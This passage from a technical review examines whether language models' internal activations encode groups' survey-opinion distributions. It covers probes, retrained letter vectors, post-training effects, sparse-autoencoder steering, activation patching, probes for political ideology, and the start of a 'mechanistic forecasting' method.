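A last-layer probe has the same formula, with its own vectors $\theta_k$ in place of $u_k$. If the training loss is the KL divergence between the survey shares and the rescaled probabilities, each training example also updates the letter rows by the same rule that would update the probe. Llama's unembedding has about 128,000 rows and 525 million weights, but this training doesn't change the rows for other tokens, because they have no effect on $q(k)$. On two-option questions, it changes 8,192 weights, as many as the probe has.

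Retraining the unembedding is thus nearly the same as fitting a last-layer probe that starts from the model's own letter vectors. The retrained unembedding may have done slightly worse because the model rescales $x$ just before the unembedding, or because the best probe is at an earlier layer.

The experiment shows that a linear readout can still recover the information at the end of the model, so the later layers have not destroyed it. But it does not independently confirm the probing result, because the new letter vectors are trained on survey answers, just as a probe is. They can therefore pick up the same patterns in how people answer surveys, and can improve just as much without distinguishing one group from another.

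The experiment also does not show that the unembedding is the cause. The letter scores are poor because the letter vectors and the residual-stream vector are mismatched, and a researcher could change either one. For example, they could keep the unembedding fixed and train only the last layer to write its estimate along the existing letter vectors. If that also closed the gap, the same reasoning would identify the last layer as the cause.

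The model also uses the row for "A" whenever "A" might come next in other text, such as exam answers, lists and sentences that begin with the word "A". Pretraining fitted the row to all of these uses together, so new rows that suit Pew's questions might make the model worse at predicting other text.

### What new letter vectors can correct

With two options, everything depends on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For the model it is

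$$\ln\frac{q(A)}{q(B)}=(u_A-u_B)\cdot x,$$

and for the probe it is $(\theta_A-\theta_B)\cdot x$. Replacing one difference vector with the other can correct several kinds of error, and only some of them involve knowledge that the answers fail to express. Suppose one group really splits 60/40 and another 40/60:

| Error | Model's predictions for the two groups | What corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Too extreme | 90/10 and 10/90 | Multiply the log-odds by 0.18 |
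| Preference for "A" | 90/10 and 80/20 | Subtract 1.79 from the log-odds |
| Groups not distinguished | 90/10 and 90/10 | Nothing that uses only these probabilities |

In the first two cases, the letter probabilities already separate the groups correctly, and a single number fitted to survey data corrects them. New letter vectors can make both corrections. They can shorten the difference vector, which makes every prediction less extreme, and they can approximate a fixed offset, because residual-stream vectors for different prompts have much in common. Robbani found that in Mistral-7B the vectors for different groups are nearly parallel.

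The last case is the only one where the correction must come from information in $x$ that the letter probabilities do not reflect. The unembedding experiment makes all these corrections at once, so its figures do not show how much each contributes. A more informative version would first fit a temperature, then add an offset for each letter, then retrain the full vectors. Only the improvement from the last step would need the activations.

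Simple corrections can bring a model's answers much closer to people's. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, corrected the outputs of 15 models without using any activations. They obtained each prediction by asking for percentages, by sampling five answers to one prompt, or by collecting one answer to each of five paraphrases. They then fitted a regression to predict the share of people who chose an option from the share the model gave it. If a model predicted 60% for an option that 25% of people chose, the regression received only the pair (0.60, 0.25), without the question, the group or the option's letter.

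This raised the alignment score on questions left out of the training by an average of 16.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It helped in 94.8% of the combinations of dataset, model and method, and one to ten real opinion distributions were usually enough to fit it. On OpinionQA, the score for answers sampled from prompts that named a group rose from 72.7 to 89.4, averaged over the strongest model from each of five families. The score for percentages rose much less, from 83.4 to 86.5.

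Part of this improvement comes only from making the predictions more even. On the World Values Survey with no group in the prompt, nine of the fifteen corrected scores for those five models are exactly 80.3, although the corresponding uncorrected scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. Most likely, the fitted regression does not use its input and gives every option the same share, which would make 80.3 the score of an even spread. If a correction that discards the model's prediction can improve the score this much, a similar improvement from new letter vectors is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

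In the base model Mistral-7B, however, a fitted temperature barely reduced the error of the letter probabilities, while a probe reduced it substantially. Most of the models that Kambhatla and colleagues corrected had been post-trained, so excessive confidence may cause much of the error in assistants but little of it in base models.

### What post-training changes

Post-training cannot be the whole cause of the gap between a model's knowledge and its answers. Robbani's probe outperformed the probabilities that a base model, which has had no post-training, assigned to the answer letters. Robbani concludes that part of the problem predates post-training.

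Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and give replies people prefer. In earlier work, Tam had fitted a probe to tell Republicans' tweets from Democrats', using the Instruct model's activations on 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress. At layer 18 the probe reached an AUC of 0.935, meaning that in 93.5% of pairs with one tweet from each party, it gave the Republican's tweet the higher score. The probe's weights define a direction $\hat\omega$, and the partisan score of any text with activation vector $h$ is $h\cdot\hat\omega$.

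Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, some political ("Medicare for All would") and some not ("The best way to cook a steak is"). The base model's scores ran from −0.500 to 1.253, the Instruct model's only from −0.011 to 0.388. The texts differed in the same way. The base model continued the Medicare sentence with "be a disaster for the American people", while the Instruct model described the proposal neutrally.

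Tam concludes that the model inherits the partisan signal from pretraining, and that post-training compresses the signal and disconnects it from the output. The best evidence comes from steering, in which Tam added directions associated with partisan rhetoric to each model's activations while it was writing. When the direction for attacks on Joe Biden was added, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them evenly.

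Parts of this answer are less certain than the steering result. The probe was fitted only to the Instruct model, and Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan leanings. Without a probe fitted to the base model, the narrower range does not show that a partisan signal shrank. The Instruct model often restarted the sentence instead of continuing it, which suggests that it received the prompts as chat messages. If so, some of the difference in scores may come from the format.

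Steering also moved the partisan scores by identical amounts in both models, which Tam treats as a sign that the Instruct model's representations still respond. But adding a fixed vector to $h$ changes $h\cdot\hat\omega$ by the same amount in any model, so this result was guaranteed. Post-training seems to have weakened the link between these activations and the text. "Severing" the pathway is too strong a description, because in Tam's earlier work, pushing along the full partisan direction made the Instruct model reverse its stances.

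The study also concerns the tone a model takes when the prompt names no group. A model that writes neutrally about Medicare could still predict that most Republicans oppose expanding it. Tam's result makes it plausible that post-training can leave political information in the activations while changing how the model uses it, but Tam didn't measure this for opinion distributions.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) directly measured how post-training affects predictions, though of behavior in psychology experiments rather than opinions. Their dataset contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. They compared how much probability base models and their post-trained versions gave to people's actual responses. The base model gave them a higher probability in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

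The average effects were small, with a standardized difference of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But they grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people.

Binz and colleagues also found that the post-trained models' most likely answers matched people's responses less often than before. Overconfidence alone would not have changed those answers, so post-training had changed which answers the models favored. Adjusting the temperature can correct overconfidence, but it can't change which answer is most likely.

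The evidence from surveys is more mixed. Kambhatla and colleagues prompted four versions of OLMo-2-7B for percentages. OLMo-2-7B is an open model whose developer releases a copy after each stage of training. Post-training lowered alignment on OpinionQA and on a global survey about science and health, but raised it on the World Values Survey. On the first two surveys, the output correction helped the post-trained versions much more than the base model. This would be expected if post-training had mainly distorted the percentages, but the correction's tendency to flatten predictions could also produce the same pattern.

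### Predicting a text is not estimating a population

Why would a base model, which has had no post-training, give poor shares? A tempting answer is that next-token training rewards the likeliest answer. It doesn't. If a share $p(k)$ of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with token $k$, the average training loss on them is

$$L=-\sum_k p(k)\ln q(k),$$

and this is smallest when $q(k)=p(k)$. Pretraining therefore rewards accurate shares, but they are shares of texts and not of people.

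A prompt that ends in "Answer:" resembles several kinds of text. It might be a form filled in by a member of the group, but it might also be an exam question followed by the correct letter. Suppose that a quarter of the texts that begin like the prompt are completed surveys, in which the group splits 60/40, and that the rest are quizzes whose answer happens to be "A". The best possible probability for "A" is then

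$$0.25\times 0.60+0.75\times 1=0.90.$$

A model could represent the 60/40 split exactly and still be correct to predict 90/10 for the text. For another group that splits 40/60, the same calculation gives 85/15. The 20-point difference between the groups shrinks to five points, and the prediction gets the second group's majority answer wrong. The model is still working correctly, and its letter vectors are well placed for the text they have to predict. A probe could still recover both splits if the model represents them separately before combining them with its estimate of the kind of text.

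These proportions are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the example shows how an estimate can be present at the last layer while the letter probabilities are far off. It also shows why applying the same correction to every output may not be enough. If the quiz answer would be "A" for one question and "B" for another, the distortion changes direction between questions, and we would need the activations to know which way to correct it.

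Even a text that is clearly a survey form has one author. If the text has already revealed something about that author, the model should predict that person's answer, and it may be justified in giving one answer a probability close to 1. Also, the people who write in public as Republicans or as Southerners are not a random sample of either group, so their answers can differ from those that Pew collects.

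Persona prompts often make the mismatch worse, because they call for a typical group member's answer. Liu and colleagues also point out that under greedy decoding, where the program always outputs the most likely token, only the top answer affects the reply. A model that splits its probability 60/40 between two answers then gives the same reply as one that splits it 90/10. Post-training that judges such replies does nothing to keep the probabilities near the real shares.

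If the task causes the error, a prompt that asks for the right quantity should reduce it without retraining. Asking for percentages does this in many models, including the three that Liu and colleagues tested on the World Values Survey. The comparison is weaker evidence about base models, because they do not reliably follow such requests.

### How the causes combine

Any mismatch between the model's information and its letter probabilities has to appear at the unembedding, whatever caused it, so the unembedding explanation is compatible with the other two. Pretraining positions the letter vectors for predicting text. Pretraining is the better explanation of the gap in base models, though it rests mostly on reasoning about the training objective rather than on an experiment.

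Post-training then appears to widen the gap. Jahanparast and colleagues found a larger improvement in the chat model Vicuna-7B than in the other two models, which is consistent with this. But Vicuna was built on a different base model from the other two, so post-training may not be the only reason.

A researcher could make a cleaner comparison with the copies of OLMo-2 by fitting the same probe to each stage and applying the temperature, the letter offsets and the new letter vectors in turn. If post-training only makes answers more extreme, the temperature should remove most of the difference between the base model and the later stages. If it also disconnects information about groups from the output, the new letter vectors should help the later stages more than the base model, even after the simpler corrections.

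## Does the model use what it encodes about groups?

To test whether a model uses its information about a group, researchers either edit the model's activations while it runs or switch the group named in the prompt, then measure how much the answer changes.

Jahanparast and colleagues report that editing a few features moves a model's answers toward those of a chosen group. Robbani found that even replacing the whole persona in the prompt hardly changed the answers. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies measure success differently.

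### Features that respond to one group

Single numbers in an activation vector rarely have a clear meaning, because a model tends to spread each piece of information over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that rewrites such a vector as the sum of a few *features*:

$$a\approx b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i .$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector, $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how active that feature is. Most of the $z_i$ are zero. Training adjusts the directions until the sum reproduces $a$ as closely as possible.

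The details of this experiment come from the secondary summary of the work by Jahanparast and colleagues. The team trained one autoencoder per layer on the combined outputs of that layer's attention heads. The training data were activations from 69,042 SubPOP prompts, taken at the tokens that name the group. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features, of which 100 could be active at once.

They then tested each feature as a detector of one group. Its *precision* is the share of the prompts activating it that name the group, and its *recall* is the share of the prompts naming the group that activate it. The F1 score combines the two:

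$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Layers 10 to 16 contained many features with scores near 1, the maximum. This is about where the probes' predictions also improve.

A high score shows that a feature identifies the group, but not that it carries any information about the group's opinions. A feature that only recognized the word "Northeast" would also score 1. To establish a connection to opinions, researchers have to change the feature and observe what happens.

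### Swapping one group for another

Suppose the prompt names the South and the team wants the answer the model would give for the Northeast. They first pick out the top features of each region. To qualify, a feature needs an F1 score above 0.7 and must be more than ten times as active for its own region as for the others. They set the South's top features to zero and replace the Northeast's with amplified values from a Northeast prompt:

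$$\tilde z_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{top features of the South}\\ \delta\,z_i^{\text{Northeast}} & \text{top features of the Northeast}\\ z_i^{\text{South}} & \text{all other features.}\end{cases}$$

The autoencoder turns the edited features back into attention-head activations, which the model uses for the rest of its computation. The team tried amplification factors $\delta$ of 5, 10, 15 and 25, chose the one that performed best on 20% of the data, and reported results on the rest.

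Their measure of success is an *improvement ratio*:

$$R=1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\text{Northeast}}\,\|\,\tilde q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\text{Northeast}}\,\|\,q_{\text{South}})}.$$

The distributions $q_{\text{South}}$ and $q_{\text{Northeast}}$ are the model's answers to the two unedited prompts, and $\tilde q$ is its answer after the edit. A ratio of 1 means the edit reproduced the model's usual answer for the Northeast, and 0 means the edit brought the answer no closer to it. The formula does not use the survey results.

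The ratio also overstates the movement, because KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap when the gap is small. If the model gives 90/10 for the South and 80/20 for the Northeast, an edit that produces 85/15 covers half the distance but has a ratio of 0.80. The last column of the table converts each ratio into an approximate share of the distance, $1-\sqrt{1-R}$.

| Edit | Improvement ratio | Approximate share of the distance |
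|---|---|---|
| Less than high school → college or more | 0.942 | 76% |
| Income under $30,000 → $100,000 or more | 0.893 | 67% |
| Protestant → atheist | 0.633 | 39% |
| Atheist → Protestant | 0.372 | 21% |
| Average of 17 edits | 0.440 | 25% |

Editing only layers 9 to 18 produced 95% of the effect of editing every layer. The effect was weaker for edits from atheist to Protestant, which the summary links to the number of highly selective features available for each group.

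The team left out ideology because its features were not selective enough. This gap is significant because ideology and party divide Americans on many of the questions Pew asks. But low selectivity doesn't show that the model lacks information about ideology. Suppose a feature represents left-leaning views and is active for both liberals and Democrats. If it were used to detect liberals, it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about one half, which gives an F1 score of 0.67, just below the threshold. The selection rule could therefore exclude the features that matter most for political opinions.

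The experiment is good evidence that information about some groups passes through these attention-head features and can change the model's answer. This alone doesn't show whether the changed answer is closer to what people in the target group think.

### A map of 169 groups

Robbani asked whether groups with similar opinions also have similar activations. The study covers 169 groups in Pew's data, each defined by two traits. Every group had at least 30 respondents, and the median was 132. The real distance between groups $i$ and $j$ is the average Wasserstein distance between their answers:

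$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{|Q_{ij}|}\sum_{q\in Q_{ij}}\mathrm{WD}\big(p_i^{(q)},p_j^{(q)}\big),$$

where $Q_{ij}$ is a set of up to 300 questions that both groups answered.

Robbani measured matching distances inside Mistral-7B by giving the model prompts that named a group but asked no survey question. The distance between two groups is the cosine distance between their activation vectors, which depends on the angle between the vectors. Robbani computed these distances at 1,089 locations: 33 points along the residual stream, 1,024 attention heads, and the MLP outputs of the 32 layers.

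The last step is to rank all pairs of groups by each kind of distance and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the pairs that differ most in the survey are also furthest apart in the model. Robbani made these comparisons separately for each pair of traits, because distances between, say, an age group and a racial group were not meaningful in the model.

The best of so many locations may score well partly by luck. To correct for this, Robbani chose the best head using three wordings of the prompt and scored it on a fourth. Robbani also chose it using half of the groups and scored it on the other half. For age and party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. The table gives these corrected ranges, followed by results for head 16 of layer 11 (L11 H16).

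| Traits | Groups | Best head, corrected | L11 H16 | L11 H16, word similarity removed | L11 H16, question in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 18 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Education and income | 33 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Religion and party | 30 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 28 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Race and ideology | 30 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
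| Race and religion | 30 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.49 |

L11 H16 is unusual because it has a significant correlation for all six pairs of traits. Robbani noticed it because it kept appearing among the ten best heads, so the choice partly depended on the results. Its scores are still far above chance after a strict correction for 1,024 candidates.

Attention heads also gave better maps than the residual stream. For religion and party, the best head had an uncorrected correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.26 for the best point in the residual stream. Robbani attributes this to the residual stream adding together the output of every head, which dilutes the signal from a few of them.

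Similarities between the groups' names could produce part of the map. "High school graduate" and "college graduate" are similar phrases, and the people they describe may also have similar opinions. Robbani measured the similarity of the names with a small text encoder and controlled for it. Five of the six correlations remained clearly significant, although the one for education and income fell by almost half. The sixth, for race and religion, was 0.23 after the adjustment and not quite significant.

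Another weakness of the maps that involve race is that they depend on the wording of the prompt. With race and religion, the correlation at the best head was 0.45 with one wording and 0.16 with another. A researcher who tested personas only by age and party would not discover this.

The main pattern reappeared in Qwen3-8B-Base, a model from a different developer. Its corrected correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 for five pairs of traits. The correlation for race and religion was 0.29, which was not significant. This model also had one head that worked for several pairs, but it was in layer 33 of 36.

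### What the map leaves out

The last column of the table is the most relevant to survey answers, because its prompts included a survey question. Five of the six correlations were much lower than without a question, and the one for education and income nearly disappeared. The correlation for race and religion rose, and Robbani does not explain why. A model that encodes groups well may therefore have lost some of that information by the time it answers.

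Distances between groups also don't show which group agrees more with a statement. Suppose three groups agree at rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. If a model encoded the rates as 70%, 50% and 30% instead, the distances between the groups would be the same. A map of these distances can therefore show correctly that Democrats and Republicans differ a great deal without showing which party favors stricter gun laws.

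The map averages over hundreds of questions, but answering a question requires information about that particular question. This helps explain why a probe on L11 H16 recovered almost none of the groups' order on individual questions.

### The same test for countries

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) made a similar map of countries. They gave three models thousands of everyday situations, such as a guest handing over a wrapped present, each set in a named country. A country's position on the map was its average activation vector minus the average for all countries.

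The World Values Survey covers 43 of these countries, which makes 903 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the distance in the model with how much the two populations differed in their answers to 33 questions and in their scores on two broader value scales.

| Model | Correlation with the survey | With geography removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.28 | 0.23 |
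| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Neighboring countries often have similar values, so the second column shows the correlations after removing the effect of physical distance and world region. The researchers chose the layer in advance. At each model's best layer, the correlations with the survey were between 0.51 and 0.54, so the ranking of the models in the table depends partly on the choice of layer.

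Naming the country raised the share of freely written answers that fit its documented customs by 14.5 percentage points in Llama and by nearly 23 in the other two models. Countries whose names changed the activations more also tended to show larger gains, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

However, other text in the prompt could override this knowledge. When the prompt also stated a false custom, Llama usually followed it. Even in situations it had handled correctly from the country's name alone, only 25.5% of its answers still fit the real custom. When Arif and colleagues blocked the model from attending to the false statement while it wrote its answer, the share rose to 88.9%. In Gemma, it rose from 17.6% to 85.7%. The information about the country was therefore still available to both models when they followed the false statement.

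The result shows that a model may use what it encodes in one prompt and not in another. It concerns customs rather than opinions, though, so models may handle survey questions differently.

The same study shows that a feature can predict a model's answer without having much effect on it. In Qwen, one sparse-autoencoder feature predicted whether the model would reject a false custom, with an AUC of at least 0.83. The feature was active in 89% of the answers that rejected the custom and 37% of the others. Switching it on raised the rejection rate only from 46.2% to 49.5%, and switching it off had no effect.

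### Replacing the whole persona

The simplest test of whether a model uses information about groups is to change the group in the prompt. Let $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ be the model's predictions when the prompt names group A or group B, and let $p_B$ be the real answers of group B. Robbani measured the benefit of naming the right group as

$$\mathrm{WD}(\hat p_A,p_B)-\mathrm{WD}(\hat p_B,p_B).$$

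In Mistral-7B, naming the right group reduced the error by about 0.004 on average, which is under 2% of the total error of about 0.37. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differ by 11 points, but the model's predictions for them differed by only 1.7.

Most of the 0.37 has nothing to do with groups, so it also makes sense to compare 0.004 with how much groups differ. The group-blind baseline's error for age and party, 0.133, is a rough measure of that difference, and 0.004 is tiny even compared with it.

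On a common set of questions, changing the persona moved the predictions of the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B by 3.9% of its error, only slightly more than the base model's 3.2%. In 64% of pairs, its prediction for a group was closer to that group's real answers than to the other group's, a higher share than for the base model. But its average error was 0.66, much larger than the base model's.

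These results all come from the letter probabilities of two fairly small models. Larger models that answer as individual respondents often exaggerate the differences between groups, so not all language models are insensitive to the persona.

### Copying activations between prompts

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. If copying activations from a run with a "Republican" prompt into a run with a "Democrat" prompt moves the answer toward Republicans' opinions, those activations affect the answer.

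Robbani first replaced the output of one to three heads at the last token, which had no effect. Robbani then replaced the output of all 32 heads in a layer at the token that states the group's identity, so that the change could spread to every later token. Each test used 12 pairs of groups and, for each pair, the 20 questions on which their survey answers differed most. A positive shift means the prediction moved closer to the survey answers of the group whose activations were copied in.

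Robbani chose layer 11 from the map before testing all 32 layers. The table compares the effect of changing the persona in the prompt with the evidence that patching layer 11 moved predictions in the right direction.

| Traits | Movement from changing the persona, as a share of error | Benefit of the right persona on the 20 questions | p-value for patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 9.2% | 0.0176 | 0.002 |
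| Age and party | 2.6% | 0.0165 | 0.022 |
| Race and party | 3.6% | 0.0032 | 0.114 |
| Religion and party | 1.6% | 0.0020 | 0.150 |
| Education and income | 1.0% | 0.0194 | 0.234 |
| Race and religion | 1.2% | 0.0026 | 0.267 |

Only the result for race and ideology remained significant after correction for the number of tests, even though its map was among the weakest. Education and income had one of the best maps but no reliable effect at any layer, so a better map evidently doesn't guarantee a larger causal effect.

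Six pairs of traits were too few for Robbani to estimate the general relation between the quality of the map and the causal effect. The map without a question in the prompt may also be the wrong one to compare, but the correlation was close to zero (0.03) for the map with a question.

L11 H16 has the most general map of groups, but it is a poor place to steer this model. Patching it alone never reliably moved predictions in the right direction. For race and religion, it left predictions slightly further from the survey answers than patching a random head did, in all 12 pairs. When Robbani scrambled the patched vector, the predictions changed twice as much but in no consistent direction. This shift away from the survey answers therefore seems to depend on the identity information itself, not just on the size of the disturbance.

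These experiments have three main limits. They cover only one model, Mistral-7B. The 20 questions for each pair share the same two personas, so each test has 12 independent cases rather than 240 and could easily miss a small effect. Patching a single layer may also do little if other layers carry the same information. Patching layers 11 and 18 together hardly strengthened the result for age and party, but Robbani did not try this for education and income. For those two traits, the good map makes it a serious possibility that several layers carry the same information.

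### Why steering looks strong and patching looks weak

The two studies could both be right even if they had edited the same model. Suppose that 40% of a target group chooses option A in a survey, and that the model gives option A 90% for the starting group and 89% for the target group. An edit that moves the answer from 90% to 89% has an improvement ratio of 1, the best possible score, but it reduces the error against the survey only from 50 points to 49, or by 2%. Steering can therefore get a perfect score in a model that hardly distinguishes the groups and is badly wrong about both.

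The effects of patching and steering differ much less when put on a similar scale. Patching layer 11 gave 42% of the benefit of naming the right persona for race and ideology, and 41% for age and party, though the second figure is statistically uncertain. The average steering edit covered roughly 25% of the distance between the model's answers for two groups. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because patching is measured against the survey and steering against the model's own answers. For the remaining traits, such percentages would mean little, because naming the persona has too small an effect or the patching result is too unreliable. Still, where patching worked best, its effect was not obviously weaker than that of steering.

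The steering edits were also much stronger, changing features in about ten layers and amplifying them at least fivefold, whereas the main patching tests changed one layer at its natural strength. When Robbani amplified a patch fivefold, the stronger patch moved predictions away from the survey answers for all three pairs of traits tested. This need not contradict the steering results, because amplifying the whole difference between two activation vectors also amplifies whatever is irrelevant to the group, while an autoencoder lets researchers amplify only selected features.

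But if these features must be amplified to change the answer, that would weaken the claim that the model normally uses them. A feature that changes the answer only at five times its usual strength may contribute little when nobody intervenes. The factors in the summary start at 5, so we can't tell from it what happens at 1, the usual strength.

The choice of groups matters too. The two most successful steering edits were between distant levels of education and income, and the team excluded ideology. In Robbani's tests, patching groups defined by education and income produced the largest average shift of any pair of traits, but the shifts varied too much between pairs of groups to be statistically reliable. Information about education and income may change a model's answers a lot without reliably making them more accurate, which would explain both results.

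A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same model, groups and questions, and compare each result with the model's own answers and with the survey. It should include steering at natural strength and an edit that sets a group's features to zero without replacing them. If the model normally uses those features, its predictions for that group should move toward its predictions for a prompt that names no group. If the features also carry accurate information about the group's opinions, the predictions should move further from the survey results.

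## Can opinions be read out without survey answers to train on?

A probe fitted to survey answers needs a survey, which limits its use where predictions would be most valuable, such as in a country without regular polling or on a question nobody has asked yet. Several teams have trained probes on other political material, including lawmakers' votes, party positions, written statements and tweets. These probes recognize political leanings well, but converting a leaning into the share of a public that gives a certain answer takes further steps, which tend to use survey data.

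### Probes trained on lawmakers' votes

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) measured politicians' ideology with DW-NOMINATE, a score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) that political scientists compute from lawmakers' recorded votes. They asked three 7-billion-parameter chat models for a statement by each of 552 US politicians from the Congress of 2019 to 2021, and began each reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They then fitted a separate ridge regression for each attention head to predict the score from that head's activations, training on half of the politicians and testing on the other half.

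The best single heads ranked the unseen politicians with a correlation of about 0.85, and averaging the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. Nonlinear probes did about equally well. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

Much of this success comes from identifying party. The two parties hardly overlap on DW-NOMINATE, so a probe that identified everyone's party and otherwise ranked people at random would still have a correlation of about 0.75, assuming parties of equal size. Shuffling the scores across both parties can't rule out that a probe detects only party. By the same arithmetic, the averaged probes must have a correlation of roughly 0.5 within each party, so they also capture some of the difference between moderates and the rest of their party.

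The models might also have memorized the scores, which are public. To test for something more general, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with slant ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has politically balanced panels rate articles. The probes had not been trained on any outlet names, so this is good evidence that the models represent politicians and news outlets along the same liberal–conservative direction.

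The team then steered the models along that direction while they wrote about nine political issues. At each chosen head they replaced the activation $x$ with

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the probe's weight vector, $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the head's activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and the side. GPT-4o rated the slant of the 1,134 essays, after its ratings of a sample had agreed closely with those of ten people. With 64 or more heads edited, $\alpha$ correlated with the rated slant at 0.61 in Llama-2 and at about 0.39 in the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. At strengths beyond 30 in either direction, the text became incoherent.

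The model wrote these essays in its own voice, as in Tam's steering experiments. The study did not test whether the same edit would change a model's estimate of how conservatives answer a survey.

### One axis or several?

A single axis suits Congress better than it suits the public, where someone may want higher taxes on the rich and also less immigration. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, cite France's National Front, a party usually called far right that supported left-leaning economic policies. They replaced the single axis with four:

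| Dimension | Left-leaning side | Right-leaning side |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Social | Progress | Tradition |

Their dataset has about 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements on 17 topics. In the activations of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for a direction that separates the two sides of each dimension. Logistic-regression probes classified 92% to 96% of held-out statements correctly at the best layers. Using the difference between the two sides' average activations as the direction gave 64% to 92%. Using the direction along which the activations vary most gave 50% to 84%, where 50% is guessing.

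A probe trained on one mixed left–right axis did nearly as well as the separate probes on statements like those in its training data. It did worse on questions from two online political quizzes, at least in Llama-3-8B. Using a separate probe for each dimension therefore seems to help most when the wording is unfamiliar, as it would be in a new survey.

Directions can also be misleading if they are taken from the wrong layer. At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the directions for economic equality and for civil authority had a correlation of 0.85, although one counts as left and the other as right. At layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. Hu and colleagues used the same method at both layers, so the separation must come from the model's processing, although they credit their method with it.

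A direction may change with the persona in the prompt. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compares liberal and conservative personas in Qwen and Gemma models and finds that the angle between the liberal–conservative direction and other directions, such as good–bad, depends on the persona. A probe fitted to text without a persona may therefore measure something slightly different when the prompt names a group.

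A model's activations can also hold information about political text that its answers don't show. In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-7B to label tweets as left, center or right, and it labeled almost all of them left. But its activations placed the three kinds of tweets roughly in order along one direction. A small correction computed from the activations, fitted to 20% of the human-labeled tweets, raised accuracy from 45% to 66%. Some of that gain may come just from learning how common each label is. The F1 score averaged over the three labels, which is less affected by this, rose from 0.37 to 0.48.

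### A position is not a percentage

None of these probes outputs an opinion distribution. Suppose that people in a group have positions on a left–right axis with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, spread along a bell curve, and that everyone to the right of some point $c$ agrees with a conservative proposal. The share who agree is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-c}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu=0.3$ and $c=0$, the share is 84% if $\sigma$ is 0.3 and 60% if $\sigma$ is 1.2. A probe trained on lawmakers could at best estimate $\mu$. How much the group's members differ and where a given question divides them are separate facts, and researchers normally learn both from surveys.

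One way around this is to simulate many different people and average over them. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) do this with the model's activations instead of its answers, and call the method *mechanistic forecasting*.

### How mechanistic forecasting works

The training data come from voting-advice tools, websites that help voters find the party closest to their views. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, for instance, lists short political statements with each party's stance and a comment explaining it. Ball and colleagues put the statements, stances and comments into prompts and asked the model which party had given the response. They averaged the residual stream over all tokens and trained one linear probe per party to recognize that party's responses, using layers between 50% and 90% of the model's depth. The probes had F1 scores above 0.96 on held-out data.

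The next step uses the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i .$$

The *value vectors* $v_i$ are the same for every prompt, and only the coefficients $m_i(x)$ depend on the text. If we ignore the effect of later layers, each term adds $m_i(x)\,(u_t\cdot v_i)$ to the score of token $t$, where $u_t$ is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. If $m_i$ is 3 and $u_t\cdot v_i$ is 0.2, the score rises by 0.6, which multiplies the token's odds against any unaffected token by about 1.8.

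To find vectors related to a party, the team computed the cosine similarity $c_i$ between each value vector and the party's probe. They kept the extreme cases in each layer, both those that point the same way as the probe and those that point the opposite way. Each candidate then had to pass a test in which they reversed its contribution and measured

$$\Delta\log p(t)=\log p(t\mid x)-\log p(t\mid x-2m_iv_i),$$

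with $t$ as the party's token. Subtracting the contribution twice turns $+m_iv_i$ into $-m_iv_i$. A vector stayed in the set only if reversing it usually made the party's name less likely. Vectors opposed to the probe can pass too, since a negative coefficient turns them around.

The team then wrote personas that state age, gender, education, income, employment, ideology and views on immigration and inequality, and that end by asking which party the person would vote for. For persona $p$ and party $o$, the activation score is the average over the party's set of vectors $V_o$:

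$$A_p^{o}=\frac{1}{|V_o|}\sum_{i\in V_o} m_i(p)\,c_i .$$

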